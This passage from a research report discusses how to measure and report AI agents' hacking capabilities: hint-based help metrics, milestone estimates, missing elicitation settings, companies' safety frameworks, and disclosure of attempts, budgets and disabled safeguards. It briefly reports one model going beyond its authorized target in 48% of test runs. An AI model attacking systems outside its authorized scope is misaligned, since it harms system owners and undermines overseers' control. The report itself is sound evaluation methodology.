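Aided and unaided scores show whether help made a difference, but not how much help the agent needed. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure this for tasks that agents could rarely or never complete alone. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions. The researchers rank them by how probable the model considers them, and an expert chooses the first one that would make progress. If that is number *i* on the list, the expert's help counts as:

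log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. The method converts the help into a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) that the model would have taken a suitable action by itself.

| Action chosen | Help in bits | Estimated chance without help |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| Second | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| Third | 3.6 | 1/12 |

Multiplying the chances for every step estimates how often the agent would complete the task alone. If the expert chose the first action, then the third, then the first again, the estimate would be 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

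This method is flawed because it counts even the model's first choice as one bit of help. An agent that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on tasks that agents could sometimes complete, the estimates were consistently too low and had little connection with the actual success rates.

Phuong and colleagues also divided tasks into milestones. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measured its success rate there, and combined the rates into an estimate for the whole task. Højmark and colleagues found that this worked well if a run counted as a success only when the agent passed every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted, the estimates were again too low because agents found routes that the milestones did not allow for. The actual success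 rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of ten tasks. The experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, but newer models can also take unexpected routes.

A more recent paper examines what evaluators can conclude if an agent fails every attempt at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the answer depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Let *p* be its chance of passing each milestone, *k* the number of milestones and *B* the number of attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. When *p* is small and success remains unlikely, the chance of completing the task is approximately:

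- *Bp*ᵏ if each failure sends the agent back to the start
- (*Bp*)ᵏ / *k*! if the agent keeps its progress

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if the agent has to start again, but multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, in which two early Gemini models each failed ten times at all four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, those failures keep the estimated risk of completing the task below 1% for up to 185 attempts if the agent starts over each time, but for only ten if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test. A person's guidance could easily raise that chance, so unaided failures can't rule out success with help.

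Another approach is to measure how much of a worked solution a model needs, as *Hint Tuning* (2026) did for reasoning problems. Models needed no hint for 36% to 50% of the problems, but for 68% to 75%, success with a shorter hint did not guarantee success with a longer one. Hint length is therefore a poor measure of how much a hint helps, and specific steps seem to matter more.

Evaluators could also count how often an agent asks for help, but an agent that asks more often doesn't necessarily need more help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions per software task, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5. The GPT models tended to proceed overconfidently. Claude solved only 9% of the software tasks in three attempts, even though it could ask questions.

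Models may also ask for help when they would be better off answering alone. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which seven models lost points for consulting an expert. Under the largest penalty, a model earned fewer points for a correct answer from the expert than for its own wrong answer, but all seven still sometimes asked. In a separate task, scores improved when a system outside the model decided when to consult the expert. How often a model asks for help therefore partly reflects its habits, and evaluators can measure how much help it needs more reliably if they decide what help to give and when.

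## What a capability report should state

An exploit test score is useful only if readers know what help the agent had, because the relevant score depends on who is using the agent. Published papers often leave out even the model's basic settings.

### What papers leave out

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor audited how academic papers report tests of language models. They searched the research database OpenAlex and found 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. They kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. A DeepSeek model extracted the details from the abstracts, and from the full text of about 4,800 papers. Gringras and Salahshoor checked its work by coding a sample themselves.

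The full texts rarely gave enough information to reconstruct a test. Each percentage below covers only the papers to which the item applied.

| What the full text states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every elicitation setting that applied | 1.2% |

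Reporting is worse in abstracts. Only 2.2% of abstracts about models with a reasoning mode mention whether it was on. The share of papers that disclose every setting has risen slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in early 2026.

Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a paper that never mentions tools probably tested its model without them. Readers can't make a similar guess about hints, attempts or feedback. The audit did not check whether papers disclose those or token budgets, so the true rate of complete reporting for agent tests could be lower than 1.2%.

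The audit also found that papers tend to test older or weaker models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best one then available. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

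To illustrate how missing settings can add up, Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools or using a simpler scaffold. The score falls to 9.9%. This is weak evidence of the effect's size, because they estimated six of the nine steps from related tests and the other three also involve a change of model.

One proposed checklist for authors has 13 items. Its three core items are the exact model version, the capability the paper claims to measure, and whether reasoning was on. Reporting these three would take about two sentences in most papers.

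The core items would not be enough for an exploit test. In the EVMbench hint experiment, GPT-5.2 has three scores for the same capability, and they differ by up to 33 points. If the reasoning setting was also the same, the core items would be identical for all three scores.

### Reporting a curve instead of a number

AISI advises evaluators to publish a curve showing how an agent's score changes with its computing budget, especially if the score is still rising when the test ends. AISI now reports an agent's reliability (how consistently it solves tasks) and reach (the hardest task it can solve) at each budget.

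Evaluators can get most of the curve of success rate against token budget from one set of long runs by recording how many tokens the agent had used when it solved each task. A run that succeeds after 8 million tokens counts as a success at a budget of 10 million and a failure at 5 million. This method conflicts slightly with METR's advice to tell agents their budget. An agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may explore for longer than one that has only 10 million, so the curve could understate success at small budgets.

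AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more computing still extends what a model can do. Evaluators would have to find this budget again for each generation of models. AISI mentions a programming test by the research group Epoch in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

In a hint experiment, evaluators should determine the minimum informative budget from runs without hints and use it for every condition. A budget just large enough for runs with hints could make the hints look more valuable than they are.

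Average scores can also hide losses on individual tasks. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even though their averages are higher. This is a good reason to publish results for each task. Those results would also let readers compare aided and unaided runs task by task, which nobody can do with the published accounts of EVMbench.

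### Planning the comparison

Clear reporting can't make up for a badly designed experiment. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist that the institute's researchers use because elicitation methods had been inconsistent and often didn't transfer between models and tasks. The checklist includes setting a suitable baseline, choosing a type of analysis, running a pilot study, keeping test answers out of development, and reporting failures as well as successes. The researchers also check the scaffold for obvious faults before trusting a low score. For a hint experiment, the baseline is the unaided score in the same test set-up.

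To keep answers out of development, evaluators should write general guidance without looking at the tasks they will score. Park and Gleason, for example, could have written theirs from 10 of their 20 cases and tested it on the other 10. Mechanism-level hints are an exception because they have to describe the flaw, but evaluators should state that they wrote such hints from the answer key.

Reporting help that didn't work is especially important on small tests. Suppose evaluators try ten hints on 24 flaws and none has any effect. If chance alone moves each score by roughly seven points, a rough estimate for a test this size, the best of the ten will on average look about 11 points better than the baseline. That is close to the 13.9 points that EVMbench's mechanism-level hints added. A reader who sees only the best result can't tell whether chance produced it, so evaluators should list every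 kind of help they tried.

AISI also uses elicitation experiments to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing resources. A report should therefore state which kind of attacker the help is meant to represent. Ten attempts with an expert's hints may be realistic for a government agency but not for an amateur.

### What companies have promised

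Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

One criterion was whether the company gives good reason to think its elicitation is thorough enough to match what real attackers could do. OpenAI scored highest, at 90%, for describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75% for recognizing the need to match realistic attackers and listing some methods, though neither gave specific quantities. Five companies scored zero.

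The frameworks were weaker on improvements made after a model is trained, such as better scaffolds. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Few frameworks tracked outside changes such as the falling cost of elicitation. On that criterion, Meta received 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse, and Google DeepMind received 50% for considering evidence other than tests of the model.

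Anthropic scored 77% on publishing the results, and OpenAI scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to inform governments about dangerous models but did not commit to making its test results public.

These ratings describe what companies promised in the documents in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. A company could test more or less carefully than it promised. Even if a company follows its framework exactly, readers can't learn from the framework what happened in a particular test.

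Laws give the frameworks some force. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Under that provision, a developer whose framework doesn't cover elicitation would be hard to fine for testing with a tiny budget.

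The wording of a risk threshold can also determine which score is relevant. OpenAI defines its Critical rating for cybersecurity by what a model can do "without human intervention" or when "given only a high level desired goal". Under this definition, evaluators may state the goal, but a success that depended on a mechanism-level hint would not by itself meet the threshold.

### What recent reports disclose

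AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that informed its decision about the Critical cyber rating from "additional informational assessments", which is good practice because it shows readers which results affected the decision. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale, so better elicitation could not raise either rating. Better elicitation matters more for models that a company has placed below a threshold.

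A report should also say whether the model's safeguards were on. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states in its introduction that the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defenses than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in.

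Other conditions also affect how to read the result. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, but no security team was watching and an error in the set-up gave it a head start. Readers need to know how large the head start was, and the best evidence would be a repeat of the test with the error corrected.

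GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI describes the model as succeeding in "every completed run", which is accurate and implies that something was left out. Evaluators should always give the number of excluded runs and the reason. Excluding a run because a server broke probably doesn't bias the score, but excluding runs in which the agent refused or ran out of time could raise it considerably.

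Twelve successes in 12 runs still leave a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for the success rate, and that interval applies only to this one network.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, listed in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, show why the number of attempts matters. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without the source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. GPT-6 Astra therefore leads by 32 points when both models get one attempt and by 31 when both get four. If one model got four attempts and the other got one, the lead would be 19 or 43 points, depending on which model got four.

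The benchmark version can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. noze also lists 39.0% on a version labeled June–August 2026. The newer tasks may be harder, or the model may have seen material about the older ones in training. In either case, the 100% is not a good estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra can exploit a new flaw.

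Ambiguous wording can hide a difference in conditions. In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in a test 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence doesn't make clear whether GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were also off. If they were on, they could account for some of the improvement.

Product names can cause similar confusion. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and the 5.1 versions are related in the same way. Fable has additional classifiers that can block dangerous requests, so a difference between their cyber scores might reflect the classifiers and not the model's ability. In its system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber evaluations, including ExploitBench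 and ExploitGym. Readers need to know whether both models had the same safeguards to judge how much of that lead comes from greater ability.

The table brings these conditions together, with two examples from ExploitBench's published design.

| Condition | Example | What readers could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | ExploitBench gives agents the patch for each flaw | They might think the agent found the flaw |
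| Attempts | GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% in four | They might compare scores for different numbers of attempts |
| Budget | GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest Zero Energy run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing | They might take the fastest run for a typical one |
| Feedback | ExploitBench tells agents which capabilities they have demonstrated | They might expect the same score from an agent that gets no verdicts |
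| Safeguards | AISI turned off cyber safeguards for Zero Energy | They might expect the public version to do the same |

General statements about test conditions are much less useful than specific ones. OpenAI is right to qualify its claims about GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities with the phrase "with the right tools and access", but readers also need a list of the tools and a description of the access.

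### Cost, comparability and secrecy

Thorough elicitation is expensive. Codex cost $35.53 per run in the repeated CyberBinGym test. At that price, testing one model three times on each of 100 tasks under all four combinations of mechanism-level and grading-level hints would take 1,200 runs and cost about $43,000. Evaluators who can't afford this could use a random sample of tasks. AISI is developing ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from cheaper ones, which could reduce the cost further.

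Measuring each model at its best also conflicts with comparing models fairly. Some scores will be too low if every model gets the same set-up, but if each gets its own, the ranking will partly reflect how much work the evaluators put into each one. For example, a company that spends far more time improving the scaffold for its own model than for a competitor's will probably find that its own model scores higher.

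Evaluators can report two clearly labeled scores for each model, one from a set-up common to all models and one from the best set-up they found for that model. The common score is better for ranking models, and the best score is better for judging risk. Evaluators should also report roughly how much time they spent finding each model's best set-up.

Deciding how much detail to publish about elicitation methods is harder, because instructions that greatly improve an agent's exploits in a test might also help criminals. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, notes that detailed elicitation methods can be sensitive to publish. Publishing exact hints can also spoil a benchmark, since future models may learn them in training.

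Most of what readers need is not sensitive. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of attempts, the token budget, whether safeguards were on, or whether a hint named the broken mechanism. Evaluators can publish these details and withhold the exact wording of instructions and hints. Without that wording, though, outsiders can't repeat the experiment or check whether a "mechanism-level" hint revealed more than its name suggests.

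Evaluators could lessen that drawback by showing the full materials to a few trusted reviewers, who could publish their judgment of how much each hint revealed. AISI has called for shared standards and for places where researchers can exchange elicitation methods responsibly. These exchanges would help specialists, but the public would still depend on an accurate summary.

Another reason to report more than one score is that some users may get more access to a model than others. OpenAI, for example, planned to offer GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first. A score measured with public safeguards on better indicates what ordinary users can do. Testing with the safeguards off gives a score closer to what approved testers can do, and better indicates the danger if someone steals the model or gets past its safeguards.

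### Reporting the EVMbench result

The main result of the EVMbench hint experiment fits in one sentence:

> On 24 high-severity flaws selected for EVMbench's exploit tasks, GPT-5.2 earned 62.5% of the points without hints, 76.4% with hints about the broken mechanism, and 95.8% with further hints about the grading.

The sentence names the model, says that the designers selected the flaws, and gives the unaided score first. "Earned 62.5% of the points" is more accurate than "exploited 62.5% of the flaws", because the grader gives partial credit. The sentence also makes the order of the hints clear, so readers won't assume that grading-level hints alone would have produced the final gain.

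By contrast, "GPT-5.2 can exploit 95.8% of smart contract flaws" would be wrong because it omits the hints, presents a percentage of points as a percentage of flaws, and extends a result on 24 selected flaws to all smart contracts.

A second sentence should report the attempt to repeat the unaided result:

> When other researchers reran the exploit tasks without hints, GPT-5.2 scored between 16.7% and 37.5%, depending on its reasoning setting.

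The full report should also give the scaffold, reasoning setting, token budget and number of runs for each condition. It should describe the state of the safeguards and, in general terms, what the hints revealed. It should include a warning that GPT-5.2's training data may contain many of the audit reports the tasks are based on.
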